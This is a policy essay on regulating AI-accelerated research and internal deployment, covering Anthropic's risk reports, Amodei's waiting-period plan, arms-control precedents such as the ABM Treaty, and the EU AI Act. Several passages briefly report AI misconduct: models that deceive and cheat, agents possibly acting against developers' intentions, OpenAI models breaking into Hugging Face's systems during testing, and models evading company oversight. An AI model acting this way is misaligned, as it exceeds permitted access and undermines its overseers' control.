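### What the public heard

METR's work also shows how different a company's risks can look to insiders and outsiders. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public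 sentence was therefore defensible, but METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

Such a report had drawn criticism before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its conclusion about automated research lacked adequate support. The report had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before full automation.

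Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

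A law could impose a duty when a company expects rapid progress or when someone observes it. The first option takes effect earlier but depends on the company's own forecast. The second gives an inspector more to check, but the faster research is already under way by then.

### Three remedies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, using the spending trigger described earlier. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because financial products change too quickly for a regulator to approve each one.

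Their approach avoids a problem that automated research creates for rules that apply to individual models. Suppose Heron exceeds the compute threshold, and its developer uses it to discover a far more efficient way to train. The next model needs so little compute that it falls below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should cover that model because a covered one helped to design it, and what should happen if people did half the work. If the law covers the company, regulators don't have to answer these questions. But Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the company must do. They say the main task for now is to help the public and the government understand the risks, which would not by itself stop Heron from building its successor.

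Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's plan of November 30, 2026, for a law that would cover only frontier companies. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons, in addition to the companies' own risk assessments. Regulators could block a training run or an internal use as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. An agency could also stop a company from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability until the company's safety work had caught up. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but gives no values for the levels.

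The waiting period is the part aimed most directly at self-improvement. A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows the chain reaction without stopping it. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version on itself.

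If the rule had applied to Heron when its training ended in March, staff could have studied the new model in April but could not have used it to design Heron 2 until May or June. They could still have used the older model that helped to build Heron, so research would have continued at about the previous pace. The rule would limit how quickly each more capable model could be used to build the next.

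How much the wait would slow a company depends on what counts as "much more capable". Anthropic finished training its Models 2, 3 and 4 roughly one to two months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could have kept it from making much use of each model in developing the next. But a developer that improves its models in small steps might argue that no single step was large enough to count. The drafters could address this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed the wait.

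Some legislators think a slower pace is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. As the magazine Reason describes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in reply to Amodei's plan, according to Common Dreams. The bill addresses internal use most completely, since a company could not lawfully build a banned system even for its own staff. It also depends on the most contested definitions, and Reason argues that it would criminalise AI that people use today.

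Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The last reason matters most here, because someone who doubts it will find a 90-day wait inadequate. A wait helps only if researchers can fix what they discover in that time.

### Would such rules do more harm than good?

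The most direct objection is that these rules burden research, which use-based rules were meant to protect. Amodei's plan openly imposes this burden. It spares universities and small firms, but a regulator could stop a frontier company's experiment before it had hurt anyone. The exemption for safety work gives only limited relief, because much research advances both safety and capability. If an engineer asks Heron to find out why a training run went wrong, the answer may improve both in the next model.

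Amodei thinks the benefits of the delay now outweigh its drawbacks. When a pause was first proposed in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models then were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. This is a fair argument for a delay if it is used for that study, and it gives a regulator reason to ask what a company did during its 60 days.

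Verifying the wait is harder because it applies to work that outsiders cannot see. Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators to check it and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The blogger thezvi supports the idea in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says companies have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also expects uncooperative companies to write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

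Outsiders can examine internal use when companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR looked for signs that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. But all four companies volunteered, and none faced a penalty for what METR found. A legal duty would give companies more reason to hide problems, though it could also give inspectors the power to demand records. A regulator with that power could read the pages that Anthropic withheld from the public, so the redactions hinder public scrutiny more than enforcement.

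Other critics say that the rules would mainly protect the companies that already lead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, makes the same charge in more detail in Freedom Bunker's article. He says that rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" let the leaders write the terms and keep competitors out. He also complains that Amodei worries at length about whether AI can be trusted but not at all about the officials who could switch it off.

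Anthropic has an interest in the plan. It sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei published it, and a wait that applied to every rival would mean Anthropic didn't have to slow down alone. But parts of the plan are odd choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, and compliance would not shield a company from lawsuits. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, it would mostly hold back the leading company and give the others time to catch up. The power to block training is a better target for Sacks's criticism. A new company that had just reached the frontier would have to satisfy a regulator that had developed its standards around older competitors. Le Pogam's point about officials also holds, since an agency that can stop any large training run has a great deal of power over a few companies.

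Foreign competition limits what any of this can achieve. Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a few 90-day waits could use up much of the lead if China did not slow down too. Neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September appeal with "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the appeal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, partly through "regulatory monopolies". The United States would need an agreement with Beijing to put an evaluator inside a Chinese laboratory, as American law can do at Anthropic.

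## The case for agreements between states on visible uses

Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's evaluators into its AI laboratories. Supporters of a third position conclude that rival states should start with limits they can check from outside. For example, two navies might agree on how their unmanned ships should behave near each other, because each can watch the other's ships without either having to explain how its software works.

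This third position, like Perault's, leaves research free, but for a different reason. Its supporters may believe that research is the most dangerous stage and still leave it out of a treaty, because neither side could tell whether the other was complying.

Lamberth and Scharre explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states need to see whether a rival is complying, because fear of retaliation has kept governments in line more than the legal force of treaties. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that when one side broke a rule of war, the other almost always did the same. It also helps if states can tell a breach from an accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German bombers flew off course and hit central London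 by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then launched the Blitz.

### Which technologies can states control?

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory in 2023 meant to answer this. They think calling a technology "dual-use" explains little by itself, because nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart. They look at two properties instead.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, how much of their development the military and civilian versions share, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert one version into the other. A 1920s battleship was easy to recognise because it had large guns and heavy armour, and shipyards built it differently from a freighter. Biotechnology is much harder to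 judge because microbes are invisible to the naked eye and the same microbe may have both peaceful and military uses. When an outsider can't easily tell the two uses apart, a state needs more information to catch a rival that cheats.

Integration, or how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, affects what else an inspector would learn. Nuclear plants mostly stand apart from other industry, so an inspector learns little about the country's tanks or submarines from visiting one. An inspector in a drone factory might see trade secrets about power systems and learn how many drones of other kinds the country could build in a war. A country therefore risks more by letting a rival inspect a technology that it uses widely.

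The two properties give four combinations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles after about 1970) | Agreement possible with no inspections or restricted ones (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (production of nuclear fuel) | "Dead zone", where inspections are both necessary and too dangerous to accept (cyber weapons) |

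Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, meant to cover everything states have armed themselves with in modern times. Some technologies changed category as they developed, so the data set contains 29 cases. In 16 of these, the technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart, and states often managed to limit it. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached only one arms control agreement on these, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

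The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could find the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch pads as the military. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its military missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the SALT treaties.

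Space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. In the 1960s American intelligence agencies thought they could recognise a Soviet bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban such weapons without a system for inspecting satellites. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite for repairs could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless.

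Distrust between the superpowers can't fully explain this pattern. In June 1979 they signed a treaty on missiles while making little progress on satellites.

### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that the conflict between detecting cheats and protecting secrets will "doom" attempts to control military AI. When the defence ministry uses Heron to plan an attack, it may run the same weights as a hospital that uses Heron to plan its staff rota. To tell the two uses apart, a rival would have to look inside the ministry's systems. The ministry would have good reason to refuse, because the inspection could expose many other tasks for which the armed forces might use Heron.

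This forecast goes beyond the evidence, however, because Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on weapons and then applied it to something more general. AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied. They left out technologies, such as electricity, that only enable or improve weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology too. The exclusion was reasonable, because states have seldom wanted treaties against things like electricity, and counting the lack of such treaties as support would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

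A treaty could also limit particular weapons instead of AI as a whole. Lamberth and Scharre compare banning all military AI to banning industrialisation in the 19th century, which would have been hopeless. Governments of that period did negotiate over submarines, poison gas and exploding bullets, with mixed results. A small armed drone with onboard AI is easier to cover in a treaty than a language model that advises generals.

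Finally, states need to distinguish military from civilian use only if they allow one and forbid the other. If two countries capped the size of all training runs, neither would need to know what the other's models were for. Each would still have to find out how large the other's runs were, and both would lose any civilian benefits of larger models. A government might well reject a cap because of those lost benefits, but not because military models are hard to recognise.

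For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities. A state would then watch for the effects of its rival's actions and would not need to know what the rival owned. They acknowledge that the victim can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable when an unmanned ship sails too close to a destroyer, but it is much worse for an attack on a power grid, where the victim might see the damage at once and take months to establish who caused it.

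### Four ways to check a limit on military AI

Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. They think arms control for AI will be difficult but possible for some uses, and they describe four ways to check compliance.

The most direct way to check compliance is to let foreign inspectors examine military software. But if the permitted and forbidden versions of a drone differ only in their code, the owner can install the forbidden version as soon as the inspectors leave, whereas rebuilding a dismantled missile takes far longer. A device on each drone could alert the other side whenever the software changed, but armies also update software for ordinary reasons, and an alert just before a war might persuade a nervous rival that the treaty had collapsed. Engineers could instead build the permitted program into a chip that nobody can rewrite, but that would make faults harder to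 fix. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that inspections will remain a weak option until someone solves the update problem.

States could limit features of a weapon that they can observe from outside, such as its size, range or payload, instead of its software. If they fear swarms of small drones that hunt soldiers, they could ban all small armed drones, however capable their software. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because a limit on only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. The drawback is that both sides also give up weapons that worried nobody. This method also can't cover AI that has no physical form to observe, such as a model that recommends targets.

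A treaty could also regulate how AI systems behave. Countries might agree on how far an unmanned warship must stay from other vessels, or how it should signal before using force, regardless of the algorithm it uses. Such a rule would not work for nuclear command, because outsiders cannot see what part AI plays in it. Lamberth and Scharre also warn that an update could quickly change a ship's behaviour and undermine trust. This problem is less serious than with inspections, because other navies would see the new behaviour the first time the ship broke the rule.

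Their last method is to control computing power. Chips are physical objects, and training a leading model takes so many that a control that misses some can still be useful. American export controls on chips for China use this approach. But running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, and a finished model can be leaked, as Meta's LLaMA was on the message board 4chan in 2023. More efficient training also weakens the control. On one standard test of image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021.

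Lamberth and Scharre therefore think that controls on compute, a method they regard as especially valuable, work best at the training stage. Controls at that stage restrict research and development, which is awkward for anyone who wants a treaty to leave research free. The methods aimed at use either miss much of military AI or require access to its software.

History is another reason to be cautious about rules on use. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Before the First World War, the law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. The rule was visible to both sides but failed because obeying it was too dangerous.

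Rules for peacetime have better prospects. Lamberth and Scharre recommend an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would require little of either side, and both would benefit from avoiding an accidental clash. But it would not slow the development of AI, and its supporters do not claim that it would.

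### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The closest precedent for a treaty that leaves research free is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also from 1972. ABM systems shoot down incoming missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to fear them, because a country that could protect its cities might be more willing to start a nuclear war, and its rival would build more missiles to overcome the defence. They therefore agreed to leave themselves mostly undefended. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) reports that the American Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

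Each country could keep two defended areas, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. Article V also banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. The State Department (1972) explained when it sent the treaty to President Nixon that each side could still develop and test fixed, land-based systems at agreed test ranges. The American ranges were in New Mexico and on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet one was in Kazakhstan.

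The ABM Treaty did not restrict research. Each country verified compliance through "national technical means", such as its own satellites and radars, and the treaty did not provide for routine inspections. Both sides promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide things from it. Satellites can photograph a launcher but not a physicist's laser experiment indoors. Harbour (1989) calls the laboratory stage "unverifiable" in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, and notes that even people who disagreed bitterly about the rest of the treaty accepted that it allowed laboratory research.

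Because Article V banned "development", the ban required a line between development and research. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in 1972 where that line was. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) quotes him as saying that the ban began when "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". A breadboard model is a rough working version built to see whether the parts function. Engineers could therefore build a laser for use in space and test it in a laboratory, but they could not field-test even a crude version, which was roughly the point at which a satellite could see the work.

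Verification was one consideration, but the Americans also wanted to keep working on land-based lasers, which looked promising at the time. Harbour describes how the White House instructed the negotiators in August 1971 to seek a ban on futuristic mobile systems but leave room to develop and test new fixed ones. The negotiators were also supposed to avoid drawing attention to this loophole. Governments may likewise exempt AI research from a treaty partly because they can't check it and partly because they want to continue it.

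The treaty dealt with radars in a similar way. A large radar that warns of a missile attack might also help direct the defence against it, and the two functions are hard to tell apart from outside. The negotiators therefore regulated the location and direction of the radars, which were visible. A country could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outwards, where they would be of little use for defending the interior.

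In 1983 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. They agreed to dismantle it only in 1989, when their foreign minister admitted it was a violation. The rule had let the Americans identify the violation before the radar was finished. But the exception for space tracking gave the Soviets an excuse, and the dispute lasted six years even though both sides knew where the radar was.

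#### The dispute over new technology

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for a national missile defence, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Many of the proposed weapons would operate in space, and Article V seemed to prohibit testing them.

On October 6, 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty did allow such tests if the weapons used new physical principles. His argument depended on the treaty's definition of an ABM system as one designed to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, took this to mean that Article V covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. He read a separate statement attached to the treaty as limiting the deployment of newer technology, such as lasers, but not its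 development or testing.

Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, thinks the wording was ambiguous but on balance favoured the stricter interpretation. Harbour finds stronger evidence in the record of the negotiations. In September 1971 the Americans agreed to drop an explicit reference to future devices from Article V after a Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, assured them that the article already covered "any type of present or future components". American officials also described the treaty in the stricter way for years. Harbour calls the legal basis for the new interpretation "very shaky".

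Smith said the new interpretation would make the treaty "a dead letter". Allied governments and members of Congress objected too. On October 14, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise under which the administration would defend the looser interpretation as legally correct but keep to the stricter one in practice.

Congress did not rely on that promise, and told the administration it would not fund any test in the 1987 or 1988 financial years that went beyond the stricter interpretation. In May 1988 the Senate also approved a different arms treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, on the condition that no future president could reinterpret it in a way that contradicted what officials had told the Senate about it. Harbour concludes that the Reagan administration never broke the stricter interpretation as the administration understood it.

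However, the administration's understanding could be generous. In 1988 the Pentagon defended a planned test of Zenith Star, a powerful laser in space. The laser would fire at rockets, but the Pentagon argued that this was not a test against missiles, partly because the rockets would be accelerating downwards instead of upwards. It also argued that the laser was not a usable weapon because its batteries lasted only half an hour. The Soviets could have seen the test but could not have checked the batteries without inspecting the spacecraft. Brent Scowcroft, who soon became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, proposed the simpler standard of asking whether Americans would object if the Soviets conducted the same test.

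#### How far the precedent applies to AI

The treaty lasted another decade after the Soviet Union broke up. In May 2001, President George W. Bush said he wanted an effective missile defence as soon as possible and that the United States would have to move beyond the treaty, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense*. He gave Russia formal notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, as the treaty allowed.

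The treaty lasted thirty years, which is long for an arms treaty, and restricted whole categories of weapon while leaving laboratory research alone. It is good evidence that states can agree on a line between research and what follows, even if they are not friends and do not regard the research as harmless.

The United States kept to the stricter interpretation partly because Congress controlled the funding and could compare the president's new claims with public testimony. A treaty on AI between the United States and China would have that protection only on the American side, because China has no independent legislature that could refuse to fund the tests if a Chinese official reinterpreted the treaty.

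AI also moves from research to use much faster than missile defence. After a successful laboratory experiment with a laser, a country is still years away from a working defence, and many of the remaining steps are visible: test flights, construction sites and large radars. The ABM Treaty could therefore ignore research and still give each side plenty of warning. Heron's developer, by contrast, could finish training on a Monday and have thousands of copies at work on Tuesday. The staff could run most of the important tests indoors, and satellite images of the data centre would look the same throughout. An agreement that applied only from the first field test would give a rival very little warning of a new AI system, unless the system needed new ships, drones or other equipment that takes time to build.

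Unrestricted research can also weaken a treaty over time. The Reagan administration pursued a "vigorous research program" under the stricter interpretation of the ABM Treaty, according to *Weighing the Evidence* by the Heritage Foundation, which wanted the administration to go further. Such research makes a banned weapon look more achievable and gives a country a head start if it leaves the treaty.

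### Three narrower agreements

States have agreed to similar limits on nuclear tests, poison gas and lasers. In the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries could detect those explosions from a distance. An underground test was harder to distinguish from a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the site in doubtful cases, but the Soviets suspected that the inspectors would spy. The three governments could not agree on inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

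The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people worldwide. It did much less to slow the development of nuclear weapons, because both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. Whether it succeeded depends on the goal, and the same is true of a rule that limits the release of AI models but not their internal use.

A ban that describes a weapon too narrowly can be evaded. Before the First World War, as Lamberth and Scharre explain, the major powers had outlawed the use of poison gas only when it came from projectiles. The drafters had probably chosen the delivery method that seemed most likely to them. At Ypres in 1915, German troops opened canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it towards the enemy, which was technically allowed. A rule that covers AI models only when customers reach them through an API would have the same weakness, since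 a developer could hand over the weights.

Governments tried to avoid this problem when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. Armies use lasers for many purposes, such as measuring distances and guiding bombs, and any limit on power might soon have become obsolete. The ban instead applies to lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever their wavelength or power.

The ban on blinding lasers depends on what a weapon's designer intended, which rival states cannot observe. Lamberth and Scharre report that the ban has succeeded so far, which suggests that states sometimes keep promises their rivals cannot check. Lamberth and Scharre also argue that arms control works best for weapons that are horrible but not especially useful. Blinding lasers fit that description, and armies did not yet depend on them when the ban was agreed.

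Rival states can agree to give up a weapon without being able to check on each other if they don't much want it, although this is not always safe. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large secret bioweapons programme for years. Few governments think they can do without military AI, which is one difficulty for the international talks on autonomous weapons. Limits that other states can check matter most for weapons that a country would be tempted to keep.

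### Why better monitoring is also better spying

States could invest in better monitoring so that they can check more than they can today, but the information this provides may also help them spy on each other. In an earlier paper that Lamberth and Scharre quote, Andrew Coe and Vaynman call this trade-off an important obstacle to arms control, because information that reassures a rival about a country's weapons may also show the rival how to defeat them.

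Governments have taken seriously the risk that inspections will expose sensitive information. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might in principle reveal whether a spacecraft was a disguised weapon, but that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". West German officials worried in 1967 that, under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the Soviets would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear plants. They also saw an advantage in the inspections, because the Soviets would have less reason to attack if they knew West Germany was not building a bomb. West Germany eventually joined the treaty.

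AI makes the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets harder. An inspector can't carry away a reactor, but one with access to a model's weights might be able to copy the entire model. Even someone who sees only the training methods could learn how to catch up. If the inspectors leave a monitoring device in a data centre, the host has to trust that it does nothing else. A more sensitive device would catch more violations, but it would also collect more secrets unless its designers restricted what it could report.

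Past negotiators often dealt with this by limiting what inspectors could see. The Korean War armistice let them count weapons only at certain ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where they could inspect. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, hosts could cover equipment that the treaty did not concern, and inspections were due to stop after a set period.

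The nearest equivalent for AI would be a method that proves one fact about a piece of software and reveals nothing else. For example, an inspector might confirm, without reading a drone's program, that it never selects a target without human approval. Lamberth and Scharre mention such privacy-preserving methods as a future possibility. A government would also have to be convinced that the drone would use the inspected program in a war, which brings back the problem of updates.

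For now, this favours agreements that need no access, such as rules for encounters between unmanned ships. These are worth having, but they cover a small part of what AI can do. A more ambitious agreement would have to apply to the companies that develop models and the channels through which people obtain them. National governments already regulate some of these, and two states can hardly verify limits on each other's companies if neither can enforce those limits at home.

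Whether visible limits can do enough depends on five questions:

1. Can a law separate research from deployment clearly enough that a developer can't avoid it by calling one the other?
2. Can a provider keep dangerous users away from a model behind an API without shutting out legitimate ones?
3. How much do those limits achieve if outsiders can download, imitate or steal the model?
4. Can a company that rents out computing power find out who is using it, and for what?
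5. Will governments accept and keep limits on AI that they buy for themselves, especially for their armed forces?

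## How laws separate research from deployment

A developer can try to escape a rule on deployment by keeping its model inside the company and calling everything it does there research. Whether this works depends on how each law defines a few words. Suppose the model Heron never goes on sale. Its training ends in March 2027, and from April engineers in San Francisco, New York and Dublin use it to write training code for its successor, Heron 2. Assume the company and the model meet the size thresholds in every law discussed below.

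### Where the EU's AI Act starts

Article 2 of the EU AI Act sets out what the Act covers. An AI developer normally comes under the Act in one of two ways.

"Placing on the market" means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models lists APIs, downloads and cloud services as ordinary ways of doing this.

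"Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, directly to a customer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A Paris bank that builds software to assess loan applications and gives it to its own staff has put it into service, even though nobody has bought it.

Under the Act, a system is a model together with the software that lets it do something. Article 2 lists both placing on the market and putting into service as triggers for systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Much of the dispute about internal use comes from that difference.

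Article 2 also contains two exemptions for research. One, Article 2(8), excludes research, testing and development only until the company places the result on the market or puts it into service, so it would normally cover Heron's training in March. Some duties nevertheless start before a model reaches the market. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which can happen before training ends. But the Commission describes these early duties as applying to models that a company intends to place on the market, and Heron's developer has no such plan.

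The temporary exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out a diagnostic system on actual patients is not exempt. The rule is harder to apply to an AI agent that leaves its test environment. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's real systems during internal testing.

The exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act has no time limit, but it covers a system or model only if its maker "specifically developed" it for scientific research and put it into service for that "sole purpose". *Recital 25*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that "product-oriented" research, by contrast, loses its protection once the system goes into service. The recital adds that any other system remains under the Act even if people use it for research, so an ordinary chatbot does not become exempt when a chemist asks it about a reaction.

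The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left both exemptions and both definitions unchanged. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. It also allows real-world tests of more kinds of high-risk product, subject to safeguards. For instance, the Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states permit such tests for products in certain regulated sectors, which now include machinery.

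The same amendment bans companies from selling, putting into service or using AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to the preamble, though, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. European lawmakers therefore still prefer to regulate AI at the point of deployment.

### Does the Act cover Heron?

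*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act probably covers models like Heron, though it calls this an open question. It finds four ways the Act might apply to them.

The simplest route is "own use". When the company gives its Dublin engineers a version of Heron that can edit and run code, it supplies a system for its own use in the Union. The company may also count as a "deployer" there, because the Act uses that word for anyone who uses a system under their own authority. Another route depends on output. If Heron runs only in San Francisco but the company sends the code Heron writes to Dublin, people in the Union are using the system's output. Pistillo also considers whether using a system for the company's own business could count as placing it on the market. He doubts this, because it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market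 and supplying it for own use.

These routes bring Heron under the Act as a system, but that may have little effect. The Act's rules for systems depend on how people use them, and writing training code is not one of the high-risk uses. The relevant duties, such as assessing whether Heron could escape human control, are in the chapter on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most advanced models. Pistillo therefore has to show that the Act covers the model as well as the system.

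His opponents have a good argument from the text. Article 2 uses both triggers in the same sentence but applies only one of them to general-purpose models, which looks deliberate. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as the annotated EU AI Act's *Recital 100* shows, also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Heron is used for development and is never placed on the market. On this reading, it is not legally a general-purpose model, however capable it is.

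Pistillo replies that under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". To write and run training code, Heron needs tools, computing power and access to the company's software, and once engineers have connected its weights to these, they have built a system. Pistillo adds that on the opposing view, the Act would oddly cover weak internal systems but not those built on the most powerful models.

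That is a sensible account of the law's purpose, but it relies heavily on Recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but do not let recitals override them. Pistillo invokes this rule himself when he rejects Recital 109, which would widen the research exemption. A court would have to decide whether Recital 97 explains "placing on the market" or expands its meaning.

Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, which a developer might say describes Heron exactly. The European Commission, however, reads the exception as unavailable to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is capable enough to be in that class. This reading supports Pistillo in the most important cases. Only the EU's Court of Justice can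 settle the question, but the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026, so a company would be unwise to ignore its view.

The company might instead claim the permanent exemption and call Heron's work scientific research. Pistillo separates science from product development by borrowing from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes them by scale and purpose. A chemist who studies less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions is doing scientific research, while a factory that tests a better production process is doing product research. By analogy, a team that trains a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be doing science. A team that makes training chips run more efficiently would not, and Heron's training code falls into the same category as that team's work.

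Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous science project, and EU data-protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A new training method could also appear in a journal and then become the basis of a product. Heron's developer would probably lose anyway, because it trained Heron as a general model and not "specifically" for science.

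The company could avoid the Act more easily by ending Dublin's access to Heron. If nobody in the Union uses Heron or its output, none of the four routes clearly applies. The Act would cover Heron 2 when the company sold it in Europe, but by then Heron would have finished its work.

### American laws that name internal use

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act mention internal use directly, which avoids some of this argument. Kwon and Casper explain that both laws define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Heron's developer never does this, so it does not have to publish the transparency report that the two states require before deployment.

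Other provisions do apply to internal use. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review those assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

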